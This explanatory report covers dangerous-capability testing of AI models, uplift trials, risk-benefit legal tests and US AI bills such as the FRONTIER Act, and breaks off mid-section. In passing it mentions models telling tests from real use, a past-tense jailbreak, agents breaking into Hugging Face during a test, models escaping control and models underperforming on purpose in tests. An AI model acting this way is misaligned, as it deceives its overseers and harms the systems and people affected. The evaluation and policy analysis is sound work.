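# When does a deployed AI model pose an unreasonable risk? Dangerous-capability tests, thresholds and forecasts

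## What is judged when a model is deployed, and how models are tested

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into protected computer networks. Developers run these tests before they deploy a model, that is, make it available in a product or through an online interface that other programmers can build on. Outside evaluators and government institutes also run some of them. The results inform the decision to release the model, release it with restrictions or hold it back. That decision depends on whether the model poses an unreasonable risk, which is roughly a risk too great to accept given its likelihood and severity, the model's benefits and what it would take to make the model safer.

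No test measures unreasonable risk directly. A test produces a score, a transcript or a difference between two groups of people, and someone must then argue from that result to a claim about the world. Disputes over a release often arise because people use the same result to answer different questions.

### Four questions about one model

- What can the model do? This is its capability. The answer depends on elicitation, the effort testers make, through prompts, tools or further training, to bring out the most the model can do.
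- What could a person achieve with it? The relevant quantity is uplift: how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it.
- What do its safeguards prevent? Safeguards include training the model to refuse, filters on what goes in and comes out, monitoring, and limits on who gets access.
- What will a later model do? This is a forecast, and present test scores are only part of the evidence for it.

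The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a newer model, gives results on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 279 questions about practical laboratory work. On the 107 questions that need no images, human experts scored 21.1%, and Beam ranks among the highest-scoring models. Models like these therefore have at least the virology knowledge that the questions test.

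It is much less clear whether a person could do more harm with such a model. Some experts argue that a novice would still have to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures by hand, and trials have had mixed results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a misuse from start to finish. If the public version refuses dangerous questions, an ordinary user gets little of that knowledge without a jailbreak, an input that gets around the refusal. But if the developer has published the model's parameters (an open-weight model), anyone with some skill can remove the safeguards. Next year's model may know more, or may be able to watch a video of someone's lab work and correct it, which is a reason to prepare but does not make this year's model more dangerous.

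The answers for a single model could therefore be "yes", "perhaps", "most of it" and "more", and a headline about a model that beats virologists covers only the first.

### Where the tests came from

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that these tests should be treated as a separate class. The group included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics. Existing evaluations covered matters such as bias, toxicity and truthfulness, and very few addressed harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The group proposed two new kinds of evaluation. Dangerous-capability evaluations test what a model can do, and alignment evaluations test whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. They listed nine capabilities to look for, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and situational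 awareness, which is a model's ability to tell whether it is in training, under test or in use. They also offered a rule of thumb that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Under that rule, capability is assessed first, and the developer must then show that its controls work.

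Company policies followed the same year. The British government encouraged the leading developers to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November 2023, and its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) set out what a good policy might contain. The central idea was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company names risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular protections at each, and prepares to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the protections are ready. Thresholds were to be based on observations specific enough for different observers to agree on whether a model had met them. *Emerging processes* acknowledged that the science of evaluation was not yet mature enough to provide tests that would reliably catch every identified risk, and it suggested lower buffer thresholds as a precaution. In 2025 alone, according to Bengio and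 colleagues, twelve companies published or updated such policies, now usually called frontier AI safety frameworks.

### Five kinds of test

Every test is based on a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes how this work usually proceeds. A developer picks a broad danger such as biological weapons, works out with specialists how an attack might happen, and builds tests for the steps where a model could help. The tests depend on the details of the threat, because helping someone build a weapon takes different abilities from helping someone steal one.

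Question sets, or benchmarks, are the cheapest kind of test. A computer can usually score them, an assessment built on them takes days, and the results can be compared between models and over time. They mostly measure knowledge, not the ability to carry out a task. Sometimes they measure even knowledge poorly, because a model may find the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut or may have seen the questions in training. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, because once most models score near the top, the results no longer distinguish between them. LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology, appeared in July 2024. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reports that by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access.

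Automated tasks with tools test more directly what a model can do. Testers give the model a working environment, such as a terminal and some code, and score whether it finishes the job. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. Other sets use real software faults or research-engineering problems that human experts have also attempted. These tasks show whether a model can complete a series of steps, but they can overstate risk because they cover only part of what a real attacker faces. They can also understate it, because a model that gets stuck on a problem any human could fix may score zero, even though a human and the model together would have carried on. Results also depend heavily on scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and memory. Bengio and colleagues note reports that third parties used scaffolding to get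 stronger cyber capabilities from some models than tests before release had found.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model. They can adapt to the model's responses, so they find problems that nobody thought to write a test question about. But the results vary with the team's members, the number of rounds and the tools available, and a team's failure to find problems does not show that none exist. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) make the more basic criticism that most such exercises end when the model produces harmful text, without checking whether a user could act on it or could have got as far with a search engine.

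Trials that compare people with and without the model address exactly that gap. Organisers assign participants at random to use the model or to manage with ordinary resources such as web search, then compare how well they perform. Vaccaro and colleagues want a third arm in which the model works alone, to catch cases where the person merely passes on its answer. They express the result as a ratio,

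U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it),

so that 1 means no help and 5 means a fivefold improvement. If nobody succeeds unaided and somebody succeeds with the model, U is infinite, and they treat this as a flag for the highest scrutiny. The ratio has an obvious weakness, which is that it hides the starting point. A rise in success from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give U = 5, and for most threat models the second is far more alarming.

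Trials come closest to measuring uplift directly, but they leave out the harmful act itself. Law, treaties and prudence keep researchers from having volunteers make a weapon, so participants do a harmless task instead, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and someone must argue that skill at this task predicts skill at making a weapon. Control participants may secretly use an AI model, and the developer may update the model being tested partway through the trial. Definitions of uplift also vary. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that some organisations mean any gain in human performance, others mean help to bad actors, and OpenAI has used the word for the improvement of one model version over another. Trials are also slow, often taking months while new models come out. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using a regression to predict uplift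 from cheap benchmark scores and keeping human trials for spot checks. This would work only as long as the relation between scores and uplift in earlier models held for new ones.

Safeguard tests examine the model as users will encounter it, with its guardrails in place. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* separates them from maximal-capability evaluations, in which testers work on the model before guardrails are added and may train it further to find its upper limit. In safeguard tests, testers mostly try prompts, either looking for a jailbreak that defeats all the guardrails or checking one area, such as the creation of new pathogens. These tests range from cheap automated runs to long, expensive attacks by skilled people.

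A model can do well on a safeguard test and still have the dangerous capability. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing chemical, biological and cyber capabilities, found that providers' hidden filters returned empty replies at rates from 0 to 78.6% across the twelve models it covered. Such a filter can raise a product's safety score, but a thief who copies the model's parameters gets the model without the filter. Safeguard tests also can't cover every phrasing an attacker will think of. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get past a model's safety training.

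Safeguard tests used to be a secondary concern. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit evaluator, told Transformer early in 2025 that companies were implicitly relying on low capability scores to argue that their models were too weak to do anything dangerous and so needed no further defence. In the same article Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety research group, predicted that such "inability arguments will fail over the next year". That more or less happened in biology, where several large developers released models with extra protections during 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

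### Single bottlenecks and whole threats

The Frontier Model Forum also sorts assessments by the argument they support, regardless of which tests they combine. The simplest argument is that a new model should be safe if it consistently scores below one the developer has already judged safe to release. This argument doesn't apply to models that outperform their predecessors, and for those the Forum distinguishes bottleneck assessments from threat simulations.

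A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model helps with a step that experts believe stops most would-be attackers. If that step is laboratory skill, testers check whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory protocols, often using a trained specialist's performance as the bar. If novices using the model stay well below that bar, the argument is that the barrier to an attack remains. Testers can clear the model by showing that it does not remove this one bottleneck, which saves time and effort. The Forum estimates that the assessment takes a few days to a couple of weeks for models near a threshold of concern.

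The inference holds only if the attack requires the missing capability and the attacker cannot get it elsewhere. Experts may have misjudged which step is essential. Two models may each supply what the other lacks, or a tool released six months later may raise the model's abilities above the threshold. Conversely, removing one bottleneck does not necessarily make the whole attack possible, so a high virology score justifies precautions or closer study but does not by itself show that the model is dangerous.

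A threat simulation tests a process from start to finish, so testers need not assume which step matters. Novices might attempt a long sequence of stand-in tasks with and without the model, or the model might have to find and exploit unknown flaws in a test network with no human guidance. The result comes closer to an estimate of risk. It can overstate the risk, because organisers give participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find for himself, or understate it, because a small trial can miss a real effect. Such studies are so expensive that the Forum suggests running them from time to time to gauge the general level of danger, rather than for every release.

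### Two ways to be wrong

A developer can mistakenly approve a dangerous model or restrict a harmless one. Approving a dangerous model may contribute to mass deaths, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. Restricting a harmless model does milder, more widely spread harm. Medical researchers lose a useful assistant, and defenders lose a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, since attack and defence use the same skill. The developer can lift a needless restriction later, but users can't recover the time they lost.

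Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, L the loss from wrongly clearing it and C the loss from wrongly restricting it. Restricting the model has the lower expected loss when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, that is, when p is greater than C/(C + L). If L is 99 times C, restriction is better whenever p is above one in a hundred. A company can therefore sensibly put safeguards on a model that is probably harmless, while someone who sets a high value on the lost benefits will ask for more evidence first. Nobody knows L or C with any precision, and this is a large part of the disagreement.

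The Frontier Model Forum holds that missing a harmful capability has graver consequences than running extra tests. That is hard to dispute, but withholding a model sacrifices far more than running extra tests does, so it needs a stronger justification.

Trial statistics involve the same trade-off between missed effects and false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues give priority to avoiding missed effects. They recommend enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters (their example is U = 5), at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the false-alarm rate for new causal claims at 0.5%. With the same number of participants, this stricter rule misses more real effects, so it suits scientists trying to build reliable knowledge better than a developer deciding on a release. Under either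 rule, a trial that finds no significant difference does not prove safety unless researchers also show that any effect lies below a limit they set beforehand.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and drops significance tests for uplift studies altogether in favour of a detailed description of how a model changes people's work. One reason it gives is that regulators and designers do not currently need a yes-or-no answer. But developers do need one each time a model is ready for release.

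There are four main views on how to make that yes-or-no decision. One is to weigh a model's risks against its benefits and the cost of reducing the risks, as with other products. Another is to set capability thresholds in advance and require safeguards, or no release, once a model reaches them. A third is to count only marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what web search and existing models already make possible. The last is to act before a capability is dangerous, keeping a safety margin because tests miss things and protections take time to build.

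## The case for weighing a model's risks against its benefits

American courts were deciding what makes a risk "unreasonable" long before anyone applied the term to AI, mostly in cases about everyday products. They usually consider a risk unreasonable when the likelihood of a harm, multiplied by its severity, outweighs what people would lose by reducing the risk. That loss may be some of the product's usefulness or the cost of making it safer. People who want to judge AI models the same way argue that nearly everything useful can kill someone, and that a rule based only on danger would ban cars and most surgery.

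### Barges, lawn mowers and chemicals

The usual starting point is *United States v. Carroll Towing*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 1947. In January 1944, a tug's crew had been shifting mooring lines in New York harbour when the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour owned by the US government, broke loose. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge, and it sank. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have raised the alarm in time for nearby tugs to pump out the water. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended.

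Judge Learned Hand wrote the test as an inequality. Let P be the probability that the barge breaks away, L the loss if she does, and B the burden of adequate precautions. The owner is negligent if

B < P × L.

Hand never put numbers into his formula. The January days were short, the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, and crews were constantly moving barges, so he thought it fair to expect the barge's owner to keep a man aboard during working hours. The owner had to bear part of the loss.

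As written, the formula compares the cost of a precaution with the whole expected loss, which is correct only if the precaution removes the danger entirely. Most precautions only reduce the danger, so economists who later took up Hand's test compare the cost with the resulting reduction in expected loss. The example below does the same.

Congress used the phrase "unreasonable risk" in the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, which created a commission to set safety standards for household goods, but did not define it. In *Southland Mower v. CPSC* (1980), manufacturers challenged a standard for walk-behind lawn mowers that required the blade to stop within three seconds of the user letting go of the handle. Mower blades were injuring about 77,000 Americans a year. The appeals court adopted a balancing test from tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. Under this test, the Commission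 may regulate if the severity of the injury, weighted by its likelihood, outweighs the harm the rule does to manufacturers and consumers. The court upheld the blade-stopping rule but struck down a requirement to shield the chute that throws out the grass, because the Commission had too little evidence of injuries there. In 1981 Congress wrote the comparison into the statute, so the Commission must now find that a rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs.

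The Toxic Substances Control Act uses the term "unreasonable risk" differently. Under the original 1976 Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) weighed a chemical's dangers against its economic value. In 1991 a court threw out most of the agency's ban on asbestos, largely because the EPA had not shown that milder measures would fail. Since Congress amended the Act in 2016, the EPA has had to decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk without considering cost or other nonrisk factors. It considers cost only afterwards, when it chooses what to do about the risk, and it can exempt critical uses.

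An AI statute that banned "unreasonable risk" without defining it would therefore leave open whether a model's benefits could make a serious risk acceptable. They could if a court read the phrase as in the lawn-mower case, but if it followed the chemicals statute, the benefits would affect only the choice of restrictions.

### What the arithmetic requires

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that someone could use a certain model to cause a $10 billion catastrophe, and that the probability of this in any year is p. A safeguard costing $20 million a year would halve that probability. The expected saving is

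(p / 2) × $10 billion = p × $5 billion,

which exceeds $20 million when p is greater than 0.004. The safeguard is worth buying only if the yearly probability is above 0.4%, or one in 250.

Suppose the developer asks ten experts for p. Seven answer 0.1% and three answer 2%. The median estimate is 0.1%, which is too low to justify the safeguard. The average is 0.67%, at which the $20 million safeguard saves an expected $33.5 million. The balancing test does not settle which figure to use. Anyone trying to minimise expected losses should use the average, because the three worried experts may be right and the loss would then be large. The developer could fairly object that this lets three of the ten experts determine the result.

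The disagreement matters less for measures that are very cheap or very expensive. A safeguard with the same effect that cost $1 million would be worth buying at any probability above 0.02%, which is below every expert's estimate. Withholding the model would remove the whole risk, but if users would lose $2 billion a year in benefits, it would be worthwhile only at a probability above 20%, ten times the highest estimate. Given these ten experts' estimates, only safeguards costing between $5 million and $100 million a year are in dispute. So a developer can often justify basic precautions without settling the argument about probability, but it can't use the same evidence to show that an expensive precaution is unnecessary.

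The arithmetic also rests on contestable assumptions. It treats a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths as equivalent to the certain loss of 100 lives, although many people would pay more to avoid the larger disaster. It also adds up gains and losses without regard to who has them. Users and shareholders get much of the benefit from a model, while people who have never used it bear part of the risk. Tort law deals with this by making whoever caused an injury pay for it, but a company can't pay for a loss larger than its assets, which is one reason to judge the risk before release instead of leaving it to a later lawsuit.

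### The standard in state AI bills

California came close to making the test law for AI in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that were trained with very large amounts of computing power and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have forbidden developers to release such a model, or to use it themselves for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Developers would also have had to take "reasonable care", a term from negligence law, which suggests that a court would have weighed the burden of precautions against the risk of harm, much as Hand did.

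Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly to which models it covered. He argued that it regulated the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous. His veto therefore did not settle whether unreasonable risk is a workable standard for the models a law does cover.

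New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred large developers from deploying a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, but again left "unreasonable" undefined. Developers would judge the risk themselves, without needing an agency's approval, and the state's attorney general could later sue for up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for each later one.

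A developer in New York would therefore have had to predict what a judge would find reasonable, perhaps after a disaster had made the danger look obvious. Hospitals and car makers face the same uncertainty under ordinary negligence law, but they have past verdicts and settled professional practice to guide them, while AI developers have almost no such guidance.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed the ban on deployment. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the Act now requires safety disclosures and incident reports and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

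The amended Act resembles California's SB 53, which Newsom had signed in September 2025. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of a few ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
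- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

This definition determines what large developers' published safety frameworks must cover. It does not limit how much risk they may take. A developer violates SB 53 if it ignores its own framework or misleads the public about catastrophic risk, but it can comply and still release a model that a court would consider unreasonably dangerous. Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits of developers' compliance from 2028. As they stand, none of the three laws requires a developer to show that a model's benefits outweigh its risks.

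### The balancing test in the FRONTIER Act

Congress took up that comparison in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill grew out of a broader draft the two published in June. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that draft had already proposed that outside verifiers judge whether a developer was achieving "acceptable levels" of mitigation.

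The July bill defines such levels as risk mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. This would require discounting both a promised cure for a disease and a feared attack for the chance that they never happen.

Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the loss it would avoid, whereas the bill compares the whole benefit of a model with whatever risk remains after mitigation. The invented model, for example, has benefits of $2 billion a year and, at the experts' average probability of 0.67%, an expected catastrophic loss of $67 million a year. Its benefits therefore outweigh the risk about thirty to one without any safeguard. Under Hand's test, the developer would still be negligent for refusing to spend $20 million to save $33.5 million. The more valuable the model, the more avoidable risk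 the bill's definition would allow. Congress could fix this by also requiring any safeguard that saves more than it costs.

The bill takes its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word from SB 53, but adds cyber weapons and replaces "expert-level" help with help "that is not publicly available". Like SB 53, it excludes risks from information that people could find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, which brings the idea of marginal risk into the definition. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the bill doesn't quantify either term.

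Most of the weighing would fall to independent verification organisations, private bodies that the Commerce Department would license. Only the biggest companies would have to hire one: those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. A verifier would have to:

- judge whether the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation achieve acceptable levels, both for released models and for those the developer uses internally;
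- report to the department and the developer at least every six months, listing weaknesses and recommending corrections;
- give its opinion, within seven days, on whether the developer's response to those recommendations is adequate;
- send a further report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds;
- refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of concluding that it fails the standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

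Verifiers would have some reason to be strict. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved fell short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

The bill does not forbid a developer to keep a model on the market after a verifier reports that the model's risks outweigh its benefits. The developer must reply in writing and publish a redacted copy of the report. It faces penalties of up to $1 million a day if it refuses to hire a verifier, denies the verifier access or makes material misstatements in its reply. Public embarrassment might persuade the developer to withdraw the model, but the government could order it to do so only if the danger was imminent.

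### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". A forecast that next year's model will be dangerous would not show that the model on sale today presents such a risk. But the power also covers development and internal use, so a model could qualify before its release.

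This definition does not include benefits. The Consumer Product Safety Act, by contrast, limits its emergency power to products that pose an "imminent and unreasonable" risk, so the risk must still be weighed against the product's usefulness. The Secretary "may" issue an order but does not have to, so he could still consider a model's benefits when deciding. But a developer could not defeat the finding by proving that its model did more good than harm, even though the same argument would satisfy a verifier.

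An order could come in two stages. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless there was no time. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within thirty days of that request. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would require a written finding with the facts and main reasons behind it, and would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a new finding.

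The finding would have to include a technical assessment only if the Secretary had already published relevant methods. A department that published none would avoid the requirement. Either way, a provisional order could come before any assessment. This is a weak point in a bill that otherwise spells out its procedure in detail. Without published methods, a developer could not know beforehand which test results would count against it, and a court would have less to check the finding against.

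*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, stresses that at the hearing the Secretary "bears the burden of justifying the order". The bill requires the Secretary to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but it does not define that phrase. The Secretary, or an officer he picks, would also preside over the hearing. If the developer challenged a final order in court, the burden would shift, because a judge could set the order aside only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspended it.

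### The bill's status and the November revisions

None of this is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House received the bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026 and referred it to two committees the same day. A month later, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote in September. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that he also wanted to add language on containment after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

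On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill. The version introduced in July would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Her outline would override only weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in force, "to create a federal floor", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes it. It would also expand independent verification, set up an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. That last power, the most important part of the outline for the balancing test, would give officials an option between a verifier's criticism and an emergency order.

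Trahan had not released the full text by 26 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new session opens on 3 January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the new session, which improves the prospects for a stricter version. A Republican president could still veto it, so Crowell & Moring consider the scope and timing of any new law uncertain in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

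### Who must prove what

When experts disagree about a risk, the result often depends on who has to prove the case. In the invented example, seven experts put the probability at 0.1%, three put it at 2%, and the line is 0.4%. Whether a regulator had to prove that the probability was above the line or a developer had to prove that it was below, the side with the burden of proof would probably lose. Existing law sometimes puts that burden on the regulator and sometimes on the company. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has to justify its rules, and mowers stayed on sale while it gathered evidence. Drug makers have to show that a drug is safe and effective before they can sell it.

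The June 2026 executive order assigns no burden of proof, either to developers to show that a model is safe or to the National Security Agency (NSA) to show that it is dangerous. ML Strategies identifies the order as Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. It directs agencies to set up a framework under which developers may give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Bullock's commentary on the order describes a programme under the NSA to test models' offensive cyber abilities. The order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or clearance. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) points out that the order also does not specify what happens to a company that declines to take part. This leaves agencies room to create incentives, so developers might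 still come under pressure to cooperate.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first release or after a substantial change. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the review would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline.

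That deadline would prevent a slow agency from blocking a harmless product indefinitely. It would also let a dangerous one through if the NSA had too few staff to finish its review in time. Human trials can take longer than the review period, so the NSA would have to rely mostly on quicker tests and on evidence from the developer.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would put more of the burden on the government. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Anthropic would be subject to this law, so it has an interest in a demanding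 standard. Still, there is a precedent in the Consumer Product Safety Act, which requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission to go to court to have an imminently hazardous product seized.

| Measure | Who must prove what | What happens if the proof fails |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | The attorney general, in a lawsuit, that deployment created an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer pays no penalty |
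| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | The Secretary, at a hearing, that adequate evidence supports a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The provisional order lapses |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Nobody | The developer may release the model |
| American AI Security Act | The developer must satisfy the NSA's recommendations | The model generally stays off the market, unless the NSA misses its deadline |
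| Anthropic's draft bill | The Commerce Department, before a judge, that the model poses a near-term risk of the listed kinds | The model stays in use |

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act relies on incidents rather than predictions. Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. It is easier to prove that an incident has happened than that one is likely, but the government must wait for one to happen, and the bill's definition may miss important incidents. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. According to Broadband Breakfast, covered incidents must occur outside structured testing and involve systems that a company offers to others, so the bill may not cover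 a similar break-in.

### Whether anyone can estimate the probabilities

Critics of the balancing test argue that it requires a figure for risk that doesn't exist. The mower commission could count thousands of injuries a year. Tests of AI models don't provide a comparable figure, and past catastrophes can't either because, as Baker Botts notes, none on the scale these bills describe had been caused with a model's help by November 2026.

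To get from a test score to a yearly probability, an analyst has to estimate several quantities. When the total is small, the added yearly probability of an attack is roughly

N × a × u,

where N is the number of people who try in a year, a is the share of them who get useful help from the model in spite of its safeguards, and u is the amount by which that help raises each one's chance of success. With invented values of 20 people, a half and one in a thousand, the answer is 1%. With 5 people, a fifth and one in two thousand, it is 0.05%. Neither set of guesses is absurd, yet they differ twentyfold and lie on opposite sides of the 0.4% line. Capability and safeguard tests can narrow a and u. They reveal nothing about how many people will try.

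Defenders of the test reply that courts and regulators have never had the numbers either. Hand conceded in *Moisan v. Loftus*, a 1949 negligence case, that statistics on the probability of an injury are never available and that the burden of care is the only part of his formula anyone can ever quantify. Judges and juries have continued to decide negligence cases without such figures.

Regulators have also acted against harms they could not yet measure. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld the EPA's limits on lead in petrol although the agency had no proof that lead from car exhausts had already harmed people. The judges treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so a smaller chance of a greater harm could justify action. They also allowed the agency to draw conclusions from incomplete and conflicting studies. In a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces,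 four Supreme Court justices wrote that an agency must show a significant risk, but not with anything like scientific certainty. They suggested that odds of one in a billion would clearly be insignificant, while a reasonable person might well consider odds of one in a thousand significant.

The reply refutes the claim that a decision is impossible without firm figures, but courts do not accept every estimate. In *Gulf South Insulation v. CPSC* (1983), an appeals court threw out the Commission's ban on a foam insulation that gave off formaldehyde. The Commission had based the ban partly on an estimate that the foam could cause up to 51 additional cancers per million people exposed, which came from a mathematical model that relied heavily on a single experiment with rats. A prediction about AI-assisted attacks that extrapolated from one small trial would have a similar weakness. In both the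 lead and benzene cases, scientists could also measure how much of the substance people were absorbing and compare the health of more and less exposed groups. Unlike chemicals, attackers adapt when regulators or developers change what they do.

The FRONTIER Act's standard of review would make estimates easier to defend. Courts reviewed the insulation ban for "substantial evidence", a demanding standard for an agency rule, but they would overturn a Secretary's final order against a model only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The government could therefore act on limited evidence, but a Secretary could also act on a poor estimate, which is why the loophole over published methods is worth closing.

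The objection is strongest against claims that the test yields a precise answer. It is much weaker where every plausible estimate supports the same verdict, as with the $1 million safeguard. The bill does not require verifiers to state their probabilities, though they could hardly compare benefits with risks without some figure in mind. If they gave a range, with their reasons, others could see whether a favourable verdict depended on an optimistic guess about the number of attackers or on good evidence that the safeguards work. Where the risks outweigh the benefits at one end of the range but not the other, more argument about p may not help, and a developer may do better to agree in advance on a test result at which it will add safeguards or hold the model back.

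## The case for fixed capability thresholds

A developer that has set a capability threshold only has to judge whether a model has reached it, rather than estimate the yearly probability of a disaster before every release. Anthropic built its first safety policy, in September 2023, on conditional promises tied to such thresholds. Anthropic (2026), a post assessing how these promises had worked, gives their typical form: if a model's biological abilities could help someone make dangerous weapons, the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.

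Developers argue for using a model's capabilities as a proxy for risk because the harms they want to prevent are so rare. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. There are no past cases to count, and waiting for the first would be too dangerous, since OpenAI tracks only harms that would be immediate or impossible to remedy. But testers can find out before release whether a model can guide a novice through a laboratory protocol or break into a test network. A model that can't do these things adds little to the danger, however many people would like to misuse it.

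A capability threshold is a better guide to when a developer can relax than to how worried it should be once a model crosses the threshold. A model that lacks a dangerous ability poses little risk, but having the ability doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous in use.

A fixed threshold also works only for abilities that someone knows how to test. Measurability is one of OpenAI's conditions for tracking a danger closely. Some abilities do not yet meet those conditions, including a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, and its ability to underperform deliberately in tests. OpenAI studies these as "Research Categories" and has set no High or Critical level for them, although a model that underperformed on purpose would undermine every other test result.

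### From threat model to release decision

The procedure is similar at most companies. At OpenAI, the biological category goes through these steps:

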